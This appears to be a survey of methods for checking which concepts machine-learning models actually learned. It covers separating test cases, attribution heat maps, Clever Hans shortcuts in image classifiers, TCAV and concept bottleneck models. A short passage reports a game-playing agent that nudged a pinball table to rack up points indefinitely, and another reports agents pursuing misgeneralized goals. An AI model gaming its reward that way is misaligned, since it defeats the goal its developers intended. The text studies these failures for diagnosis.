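It is hard to predict which cue an agent will follow. In another of their mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and found the opposite tendency. Some of these agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they often kept preferences from the first. A tester should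 therefore include rival concepts from earlier stages of training. The experiments show that small agents still misgeneralize in 2026, but they do not show how often large agents do.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Exams can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "keystone" for a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding the concept. A keystone contains a separating case for every rival that people are likely to hold. A language model may have learned a rival that people are unlikely to hold, and it can then pass the exam without having learned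 the concept.

The researchers tested this with seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time both when writing examples and when editing them. They were wrong about 27.5% of the time when judging examples, which the researchers report as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or being wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

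The paper's weak point is its comparison with people. It assumes that anyone who can define a concept can use it, and supports this with examples of mistakes that a person would not make. But the experiment did not include people doing the same tasks, and plenty of students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and still misjudge an example. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates do not describe current models. The experiment is still a good reason to test whether a model can use a concept, as well as whether it can define it.

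### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a model answers n separating cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate on such cases is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If a model passes all 60 cases, its failure rate is below about 5% (3/60), and if it passes all 300, the rate is below about 1%. If it fails one of the 60 cases, the limit rises to about 8%. The 114 runs through the wall imply that that agent would stop there less than about 2.6% of the time.

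The approximation is poor for very small n. With three cases, the exact limit is 63%. Three marked moles were enough to tell the ink classifier from the disease classifier because the ink classifier gets every such case wrong. A classifier that mixes the two cues and gets half of these cases wrong would still get three in a row right one time in eight.

Independence is often the harder condition to meet. HANS has 1,000 pairs for each template, but BERT scored 39% on one template and 0% on another, so a perfect score on 1,000 pairs from one template would be little evidence about the rest. Sixty rewordings of the same sentence may provide hardly more evidence than one case. The limit also applies only to the kind of case the tester sampled, and only if the model behaves the same way in use. That is doubtful for language models that recognise tests.

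### Where separating cases can mislead

Edited inputs may be unnatural. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tests the effect of style by having a program rewrite sentences in the style of the Bible. If a model then changes its answer, it may be relying on style, but the program may also have changed the meaning. Testers can check for this by asking people to answer the edited cases, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. They can also make an equally odd edit that leaves out the suspected cue. For example, if the suspected cue is ink beside a mole, they can put a strip of plain tape there instead.

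A model may still learn the wrong concept when developers add the separating cases to its training data. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, and BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%. To find out whether it had learned the intended concept, they retrained it with some templates left out. In one run, the training data included passive first sentences that did not imply the second sentence, but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on the missing kind, which it had previously got right every time. It had probably learned to answer "not implied" whenever the first sentence was passive.

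Pita describes the result of this retraining as a narrower heuristic. That description fits the passives, but other results were better. On sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not imply "The senator saw the actor", BERT's accuracy rose from 1% to 93%, even though the retraining data did not include that template. Developers who retrain on separating cases should hold back whole types of case for the final test, because holding back only some examples of each type would have missed the failure on passives.

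### Training several hypotheses at once

All these tests except the shifted source depend on somebody thinking of the rival concept first. McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to catch word-matching, and it could easily miss a model that relies on some other cue. One way to find unsuspected rivals is to train several models, or one model with several outputs, to fit the same labelled data but disagree elsewhere, much as Teney and colleagues did to measure underspecification. A related method, DivDis, penalises the outputs for giving related answers on new, unlabelled data. Inputs on which the models or outputs disagree may separate the intended concept from a rival, and a person only has to say which answer is right.

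*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the coin game, using a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. From this exploration, the method produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent then practised on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

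| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

Each agent played 50,000 levels, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences. The standard agent did little better than one that always moves right, and the researchers saw it jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the agent with the human choice went back for the coin. But only this agent had practised on the new kind of level, so some of its gain may come from practice. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper does not report how often an agent trained with the true reward on those levels would have reached it.

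The method found the right rival concept in a game where the researchers already knew what it was. In a less familiar task, the hypotheses might not include the intended concept, and the person choosing among them would have to recognise that none is right. The unlabelled data must also contain cases where the hypotheses disagree. If the coin had been at the end of all 50 new levels, they would not have distinguished the two hypotheses.

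## Checking which parts of the input the model uses

Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output, so it can suggest a rival concept that nobody suspected.

### Dividing a score between two inputs

Suppose a skin classifier uses only two inputs, the darkness of the lesion (from 0 to 1) and whether the picture contains ink (0 or 1):

score = 0.2 × darkness + 3 × ink

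A picture with a darkness of 0.9 and some ink scores 3.18. Darkness contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and ink contributes 3 × 1 = 3.0, so ink accounts for 94% of the score.

A contribution differs from a gradient, which is how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. Here the gradients are 0.2 for darkness and 3 for ink in every picture, even one without ink, where ink contributes nothing to the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that gradients show what would make a picture more or less like a car, not what makes it a car.

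A feature's contribution also depends on what one compares the picture with. This lesion's darkness adds 0.18 compared with a lesion that has no darkness, but only 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08 compared with a typical lesion of darkness 0.5. Both figures are correct, so anyone reading an attribution needs to know which comparison the method uses.

### Attribution in neural networks

When the inputs are pixels, researchers usually display attributions as a heat map, which colours each pixel by its share. The simplest heat maps use gradients, or gradients multiplied by the input. But a neural network is not a single weighted sum, so its gradients can change abruptly between similar pictures.

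For example, suppose the score is the larger of two values, the darkness of the lesion and the density of the ink. If darkness is 0.81 and ink is 0.80, multiplying gradients by inputs attributes the whole score of 0.81 to darkness. Swapping the two values barely changes the picture, but the method then attributes the whole score to ink.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces this problem by starting with the score and dividing it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share to the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much they contributed. In a simple version, the share R of unit j is

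R_j = Σ_k [a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik] × R_k,

where a is a unit's activity and w⁺ is the strength of a connection if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The shares in every layer add up to the original score.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two numbers, x and y. Its three hidden units compute x − y, y − x and x + y, replacing any negative result with zero, and the output is half their sum. With x = 0.81 and y = 0.80, the hidden units are 0.01, 0 and 1.61, so the output is 0.81. LRP gives 0.005 to the x − y unit, which passes it all to x, and 0.805 to the x + y unit, which divides it between x and y in proportion to their values. The final shares are 0.41 for x and 0.40 for y. Swapping the input values also swaps the shares, which changes each by only 0.01.

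Other methods fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of one input. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022), LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels and makes 1,000 versions of it with different patches altered. It runs the classifier on each version and fits a linear model to the results. The weights of this linear model are the attributions. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so an outsider can use it on a commercial product.

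LIME is slower than using gradients, and its simple model may fit badly. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) reports that LIME took about 1.5 seconds per picture of a digit, while gradients took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In another of Ross's datasets, each record combined measurements of a tumour with measurements of a flower whose species matched the diagnosis. Removing the flower measurements lowered a network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network was using them. Gradients identified them, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

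### The horse and the copyright tag

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer creates a separating case, because a horse that could do arithmetic would still answer correctly.

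Researchers now call it the "Clever Hans effect" when a model reaches correct answers through an irrelevant cue. In a well-known example, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. LRP heat maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but some for the older classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner.

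About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these pictures had overlooked the tags for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier became much less confident, but the network was hardly affected. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

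They also used heat maps to study an agent that played a pinball video game extremely well. The heat maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. When the researchers watched those moments of play, they found the agent was nudging the table to roll the ball back and forth over a switch, which scored points indefinitely.

### Printed text on chest X-rays

Many developers build classifiers on top of a pretrained model, which has learned general features from a large dataset, often without labels for the task. If the pretrained model emphasises an irrelevant cue, every classifier built on it may inherit the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues in medical scans, photographs and factory inspection images.

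For the medical test, they recreated conditions at the start of the pandemic, when few COVID-19 scans were available. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. They then trained a simple classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions.

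The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every NIH scan in the test set, but it labeled 40% of the GitHub scans without COVID-19 as positive. The test set had only 25 such GitHub scans, so the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 23% to 59%. Even a rate of 23% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

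To find the cause, the researchers examined which scans PubMedCLIP represents as similar. They used BiLRP, a version of LRP that divides the similarity of two pictures among pairs of regions, one from each picture. The similarity between scans with COVID-19 came largely from text printed on both. The results of LRP on the final classifier were consistent with this. The classifier used annotations in the upper right corner of the NIH scans as evidence against COVID-19. The GitHub scans had different annotations, so the classifier often labeled those without COVID-19 as positive.

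A developer could also have found the false alarms by splitting the test score by source, but that would have required a record of where each scan came from, which BiLRP did not need. The evidence about the text is incomplete because the paper reports no test in which the researchers erased the text and reran the classifier. The two sources also differ in age and in the range of hospitals they cover, so other cues may have contributed.

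### Trucks, fish and factory products

In their tests on photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues did change the suspected cue. They built classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish on top of three pretrained models: CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which had learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture. For comparison, they included a network trained on labels in the usual way.

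| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish, people in picture | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

BiLRP had suggested that CLIP recognised garbage trucks partly by a printed logo in the corner of the picture. When the researchers added a similar logo to every truck picture, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, while the other models' accuracy hardly changed. More than half of CLIP's errors were now other trucks that it called garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% of the other models' errors. BiLRP had therefore helped predict both the drop in accuracy and the kind of mistake.

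The fish results are harder to interpret. BiLRP showed that all three pretrained models focused on the people holding the fish. Barlow Twins did worse on pictures with people, after the researchers rebalanced the kinds of fish in them. But SimCLR did about equally badly with and without people, so its lower score does not show that people caused the errors. The mistakes themselves are better evidence, because more than 70% of the errors that SimCLR and Barlow Twins made on pictures with people were for one of the six kinds of fish that people most often appeared with, compared with 55.4% for the network trained on labels.

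Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues more to the training methods than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of a picture, and a person in the middle is often enough to make the match. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps it do so.

The factory test used a simple inspection model that compares each new picture pixel by pixel with pictures of good products and raises an alarm if they differ greatly. The researchers kept the five product categories on which it did well, such as bottles and pills. LRP showed that most of the alarm score came from the defect, but some came from fine detail elsewhere, such as wood grain or toothbrush bristles.

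They then switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail. The model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though picture quality had improved. The fine detail had been adding to every picture's score, so without it many defective products fell below the cut-off. Resetting the cut-off might recover some of the loss, but the factory would first have to notice the problem. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated inspection model, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. This score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct.

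### From heat maps to a confirmed cue

These studies suggest a four-step procedure for finding an unknown cue:

1. **Explain many cases.** A few heat maps can easily miss a cue that appears in a fifth of the pictures or fewer.
2. **Group similar explanations.** A computer can sort thousands of heat maps, so that a person has to look at only a few from each group.
3. **Ask a domain expert to name the cue in each group.** The expert can also judge whether it is relevant to the task.
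4. **Confirm the cue by removing it.** If possible, also add it to cases where it doesn't belong.

Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the grouping. For the older classifier, the horse pictures formed four groups. The heat maps highlighted horses and riders in one group, hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and the copyright tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Grouping also revealed a problem in the neural network that had passed the copyright test. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the researchers had added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding usually continued a plain blue sky. The researchers had missed the problem when they inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

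Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour with a dermatologist who reviewed grouped explanations from a melanoma classifier. Some correct "benign" answers depended on objects beside the lesion that appeared only in benign pictures. After seeing how many answers relied on the background, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." But the dermatologist was interested when the attributions covered both the lesion and the skin around it, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge. Someone without medical training might have called both kinds of background a mistake. The session involved only one expert and one classifier, and it did not test the model with the suspected cues removed.

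Removing the right evidence can also show that a model does not need it. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment by Haynes and colleagues, who covered the lungs in chest X-rays. Some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well as before, so they must have been able to use something outside the lungs, though the result does not identify what.

Montavon and colleagues describe a similar check on the heat maps themselves, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. A fast fall supports the heat map, but the result depends on what replaces the pixels. A black square, for example, may itself affect the score.

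### Why "where" is not "what"

Ross retells a story in which a father teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing out examples from a bridge. The son then calls an old red Volkswagen Beetle a sports car, because "all sports cars are red". A heat map of the boy's reasoning would highlight the car, as would a heat map for a child who had learned the right concept.

A heat map on a car does not show whether the model used the car's colour, shape or brand. Similarly, a heat map centred on a mole could come from a classifier that uses the mole's border or from one that uses only its size or colour. To find out which property matters, a tester could change one at a time, for instance by repainting the car, removing the badge or giving a family saloon the outline of a sports car.

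Some attribution methods show more than where the important pixels are. In the inspection test, the ordinary heat map showed only that some background pixels mattered. Kauffmann and colleagues then divided the attributions between coarse and fine patterns, which showed that the problem was fine detail and suggested what to change. This worked because fineness is easy to define mathematically. Ideas such as "sporty" or "irregular border" are harder to define that way, so checking for them requires methods that look for concepts inside the model.

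### Scoring agreement with people

If people mark the relevant part of each picture, a computer can compare their marks with the model's attributions. Boggust and colleagues use three measures to compare G, the set of pixels a person marked, with S, the set of pixels with high attributions. In the example, a person marks a lesion of 400 pixels and the attribution method highlights 200 pixels, 100 of them on the lesion.

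| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall overlap | pixels in both G and S ÷ pixels in either | 100 / 500 = 0.20 |
| Share of the marked area that the model uses | pixels in both ÷ pixels in G | 100 / 400 = 0.25 |
| Share of the highlighted area that people marked | pixels in both ÷ pixels in S | 100 / 200 = 0.50 |

Looking at both these scores and whether the answer was right helps sort cases. For example, a correct answer with almost no overlap may depend on the background.

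In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average such scores over whole datasets. They also use a simpler measure, which checks whether the single pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the marked area. In one experiment, they added a coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one model on pictures in which the colour matched the digit, and another on pictures with random colours. Both were over 98% accurate when colour and digit matched. The top pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the model trained on random colours, but in only 4.8% for the model trained on matching colours. When the test pictures had random colours, the accuracy of the model trained on matching colours fell to 46.1%, which confirmed that it relied on the colour.

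Agreement scores can also reveal underspecification. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network to detect smiles, using the same balanced set of photographs, and all three were 92–93% accurate. The top pixel was on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose area. Smiling changes much of the face, so none of the copies is necessarily wrong, but they might behave differently if people wore masks.

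A low score is a good reason to investigate, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model learned the intended concept, because the wrong cue can be inside the marked area. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises apples only by their red colour. High scores are also easier to get when the marked area is large. For example, the top pixel was on the skin in over 99% of pictures for all three smile detectors.

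The scores also depend on the attribution method. Across ImageNet classifiers, average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, a method that produces smoother heat maps. A developer could raise a model's score just by changing the method. Models with higher agreement did not do better when researchers reused the models' features for a different set of photographs, but that set was small and simple, so the result is only weak evidence about other uses. All these scores assume that the attributions are faithful, which researchers can check on models with planted rules.

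### Penalising forbidden inputs

Once developers know which cue is wrong, they can train the model not to use it. In work with Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez, Ross added a penalty to the usual training objective:

loss = label loss + λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

Here p_nk is the predicted probability of class k for picture n, and A_nd is 1 if input d of that picture is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The penalty is large when a small change to a forbidden input would noticeably change the predictions. The full formula also includes a standard penalty on large parameters. In the two-input skin model, a similar penalty on the score itself would add 3²λ = 9λ for ink, so training would push the weight on ink towards zero.

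Ross tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit during training but was random in the test. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures but only 55% on the test. When the network was penalized for using the squares, test accuracy rose to about the 96% it had reached on pictures without squares.

The penalty's strength, λ, is hard to choose. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading cue, a model scores higher by using it. Ross instead recommends a value that makes the penalty about as large as the label loss.

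Marking the forbidden inputs also takes work, though people may not have to mark every picture. In a small artificial task with two valid rules, marking about 5% of the examples switched the network from one rule to the other. Marking 0.2% was enough when every training batch included marked examples.

A variant of this method doesn't need people to mark the inputs. It trains one model, then trains a second that is forbidden to use the inputs that mattered most to the first. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already avoided the misleading squares. This is another way to generate rival concepts for a person to choose from.

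Later results were less encouraging. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) used small training sets of simple shapes and birds, and found that the penalty rarely beat ordinary training. The penalty did better in five of 14 comparisons on new shapes that followed the same rule as the training shapes. Tao and Shokri suggest that gradients are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, and that the two parts of the loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions.

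Tao and Shokri were promoting their own method, which did best in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Their task also differed, because their annotations marked a small area that the model should use, while Ross's marked a known bad cue. Together, the results suggest that the penalty works best when people can say exactly which inputs to forbid. Tao and Shokri point out that in that case it may be simpler to remove the cue from the training data.

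### Removing features from a pretrained model

Kauffmann and colleagues corrected CLIP by removing features from one of its early layers, starting with those that responded most strongly to text. They wanted to fix the pretrained model once instead of fixing every classifier built on it.

| Text features removed | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
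| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten features eliminated almost all the damage from the logo without lowering ordinary accuracy. Removing ten had already made the classifier immune to the logo, so removing twenty only lowered accuracy on the original pictures, to 81.2%. The researchers did not report the same correction for the X-ray classifier, so whether it would have reduced the false alarms there is unclear. Removing these features would also be a poor choice for a task that involves reading, such as recognising road signs.

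They blurred all pictures slightly before training and using the inspection models. With the new resizing method, this raised the simple model's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96. Blurring could hide very fine scratches, but it did not reduce overall performance on these products.

After a correction like Ross's, a clean heat map is weaker evidence because training has rewarded the model for producing one. The gradients can be close to zero on the training pictures even if a larger change to the forbidden input would still alter the answer. Ross therefore also tested the digit model with random shades, and Tao and Shokri's main check used new shapes instead of heat maps. A developer who penalises a model for using ink should also test the corrected model on moles with and without ink.

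## Checking which concepts the model represents and uses

Heat maps show which part of a picture affects the model's output but not which property of that part, so researchers also look for concepts in the model's internal activity.

### A concept as a direction

Each layer of a neural network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the layer's activity for that picture. Just as two numbers mark a point on a plane, 500 numbers mark a point in a space with 500 dimensions. If pictures with ink mostly lie in one part of this space, the direction from the other pictures toward that part can represent the concept of ink.

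Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as pictures with ink, and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run them through the network and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their activity at one layer.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. This is the **concept activation vector**, v.
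4. For each picture of a class, work out whether a small step along v would raise the score for that class.

If a is the layer's activity for picture x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns a into the class score, the picture's sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is above zero.

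Suppose a layer has two units. Their average activity is (5, 6) for pictures with ink and (2, 2) for random pictures. A simple way to get the direction is to subtract the averages, which gives (3, 4), and divide by its length, 5. So v = (0.6, 0.8). The table applies v to five pictures of melanomas.

| Picture | Gradient of the melanoma score | Sensitivity to ink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
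| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Because the score counts only signs, it would still be 0.8 if every gradient were a thousand times smaller and ink hardly affected the output. The sizes of the sensitivities are therefore worth checking too.

The values for pictures 2 and 4 are close to zero, so a small change in v can flip their signs. Turning v by 11 degrees one way gives a TCAV score of 0.6, and turning it 11 degrees the other way gives 1.0. In practice, v varies with the random pictures the tester draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that using ten times as many random pictures cuts the variance of v to about a tenth, but that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling because of borderline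 pictures like these two. They advise averaging the score over several runs. For example, averaging ten runs of 200 random pictures each would give a steadier score than one run of 2,000.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image classifiers, the concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, but also "female" for aprons.

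To check TCAV against a roughly known answer, its developers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong to varying degrees. A network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the photograph, and TCAV scores closely matched this measure. Fifty people who looked at heat maps for two of the networks correctly picked whether the photograph or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, captions and photographs are easy to tell apart, and most concepts that matter in medicine overlap much more.

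### Represented, used and shared

Someone who finds a direction for ink in a skin classifier needs a separate test for each conclusion they might draw: that the classifier represents ink, that it uses ink, or that its concept of ink is the same as a doctor's.

| Claim | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the concept | Read the concept from the activity for new pictures | The model may ignore it |
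| The model uses the concept | Change the concept and see whether the answer changes | The change may affect other concepts too |
| People share the concept | Compare the model's reading with people's judgements on near-misses and altered pictures | The test may miss the cases where they differ |

Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, because observation alone can miss the difference between using a concept and ignoring it. For example, two classifiers could be identical up to a layer with two units, where a₁ reflects the lesion and a₂ reflects ink. The first computes its score as a₁ and the second as a₁ + 3a₂. A linear classifier trained to detect ink from this layer will work equally well on both. Checking whether inked pictures get higher scores may not distinguish them either, because if ink and cancer go together in the data, both classifiers will score inked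 pictures higher. Raising a₂ by one while holding a₁ fixed does distinguish them, because it adds three to the second classifier's score without changing the first's.

A TCAV score is a small mathematical version of this intervention. Barez and colleagues also cover "amnesic probing", in which researchers remove information about a concept from the model's activity and check whether the model behaves differently.

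Either kind of intervention can change more than the tester intended. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out that a vector for "striped" may also capture "red". Similarly, if every inked example shows a melanoma, v will point partly towards melanoma, and a step along v will raise the score even in a classifier that ignores ink. Pictures of the same benign moles with and without ink, like Winkler's, would largely avoid this. A vector can also depend on position and stand for stripes on the left of the picture instead of stripes in general. Vectors for the same concept at different layers can affect the output differently. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking how related concepts overlap and mapping any dependence on position. When they applied these checks to a melanoma classifier, they found that overlapping concepts made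 the results impossible to interpret.

The third claim depends on who the people are. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) notes that *intraepithelial* may be an essential concept for a doctor and mean nothing to a patient. Its framework suggests two checks. If everything in a picture changes except the concept, the model's representation of the concept should stay the same. If only the concept changes, the representation should change in a way that the person would recognise. The paper argues that passing the first check is not enough.

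An easier check is to rank new pictures by how well they match the vector. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. What the vector captured seems to include business clothes.

### Oxen, palm trees and carts

TCAV tests only the concepts that researchers think to test. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the network's neurons instead. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most and crops them to the part that matters for that activation. A version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, turns the crops into a single vector that researchers can compare with any text, such as "palm tree". An attribution method then estimates how much each neuron contributed to a decision.

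The researchers used this to audit how an ImageNet classifier recognises oxen. The classifier used valid cues, including curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, but it also used neurons that matched carts. Among the neurons that matched none of the labels on their list, the researchers found some for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. This is because many of the photographs show farmers working with oxen.

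To see whether these cues affected the answer, the researchers generated pictures without an ox that showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. The classifier's "ox" score separated these from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When the generated pictures combined all three cues, still without an ox, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five answers for more than half of them. The classifier had learned something about oxen, since it still usually scored real ox pictures higher than the generated ones. But their usual surroundings also raised the score, much as ink did for the commercial skin classifier. The test did not measure how often the classifier would miss an ox in unusual surroundings, such as on a beach.

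Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 other classes, and the classifier relied partly on invalid concepts in every one. It used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers and Black people to recognise steel drums. This result is weaker evidence than the generated pictures, because it comes from matching neurons to text and estimating their relevance. It also depends on what the researchers counted as valid and on CLIP, which can use shortcuts of its own. But it suggests that a mixture of good and bad cues is normal, so the size of each cue's effect matters more than whether the model uses any bad cues.

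### Whether the concepts fit together as people expect

A model may have sensible individual concepts and still group them differently from people. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model with an existing human-made hierarchy, in which, for example, oaks and maples are trees. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to the classes within each group. If the model splits its probability only between kinds of tree, its uncertainty disappears at the level of "tree".

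They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p. The table adapts their examples, with logarithms to base 2.

| Model's probabilities | Probabilities by group | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak 60%, maple 20%, pine 20% | Trees 100% | 1.37 | 0 |
| Shark 60%, whale 20%, dolphin 20% | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| Elephant 60%, mushroom 20%, bus 20% | Three unrelated groups | 1.37 | 1.37 |

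The fall in entropy is called the "abstraction match". Two other measures show which pairs of concepts the model often confuses and which parts of the hierarchy it favours.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, most of the classifier's mistakes did not fit the human hierarchy. It tended to group things by visual qualities such as colour. Some of this mismatch may not be a flaw in the model. Sharks and dolphins look alike in a small picture, but a hierarchy based on biology separates them by traits that the picture barely shows. Labels can also cause a mismatch. Four medical experts using the method to examine a hospital dataset found that its disease labels did not always follow the World Health Organization's classification.

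Abstraction Alignment uses the model's output probabilities as a stand-in for its internal concepts, so it shows what the model confuses. However, two models with the same probabilities could have different internal concepts.

### Models that decide through named concepts

Developers can also build a model that has to use named concepts. A **concept bottleneck model** first scores a list of concepts, such as "irregular border", and then computes its answer from those scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the answer changes.

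This does not guarantee that the model decides for the stated reasons, because a concept's score can also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model gives an irregular border a score of 0.80 without ink and 0.90 with it. The model counts any score above 0.5 as irregular, so it is right about the border both times. If the last step gives this score a weight of 30, ink adds 30 × 0.10 = 3 to the melanoma score. The explanation would attribute those three points to the border.

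According to *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, training a model on labelled concepts does not prevent leakage, and measuring how accurately the model predicts those concepts does not detect it. The paper also mentions cases in which such models learned concepts that respond to parts of the input with no obvious meaning. Nicolson and colleagues describe a study by Raman and others in which bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from areas far from the relevant object.

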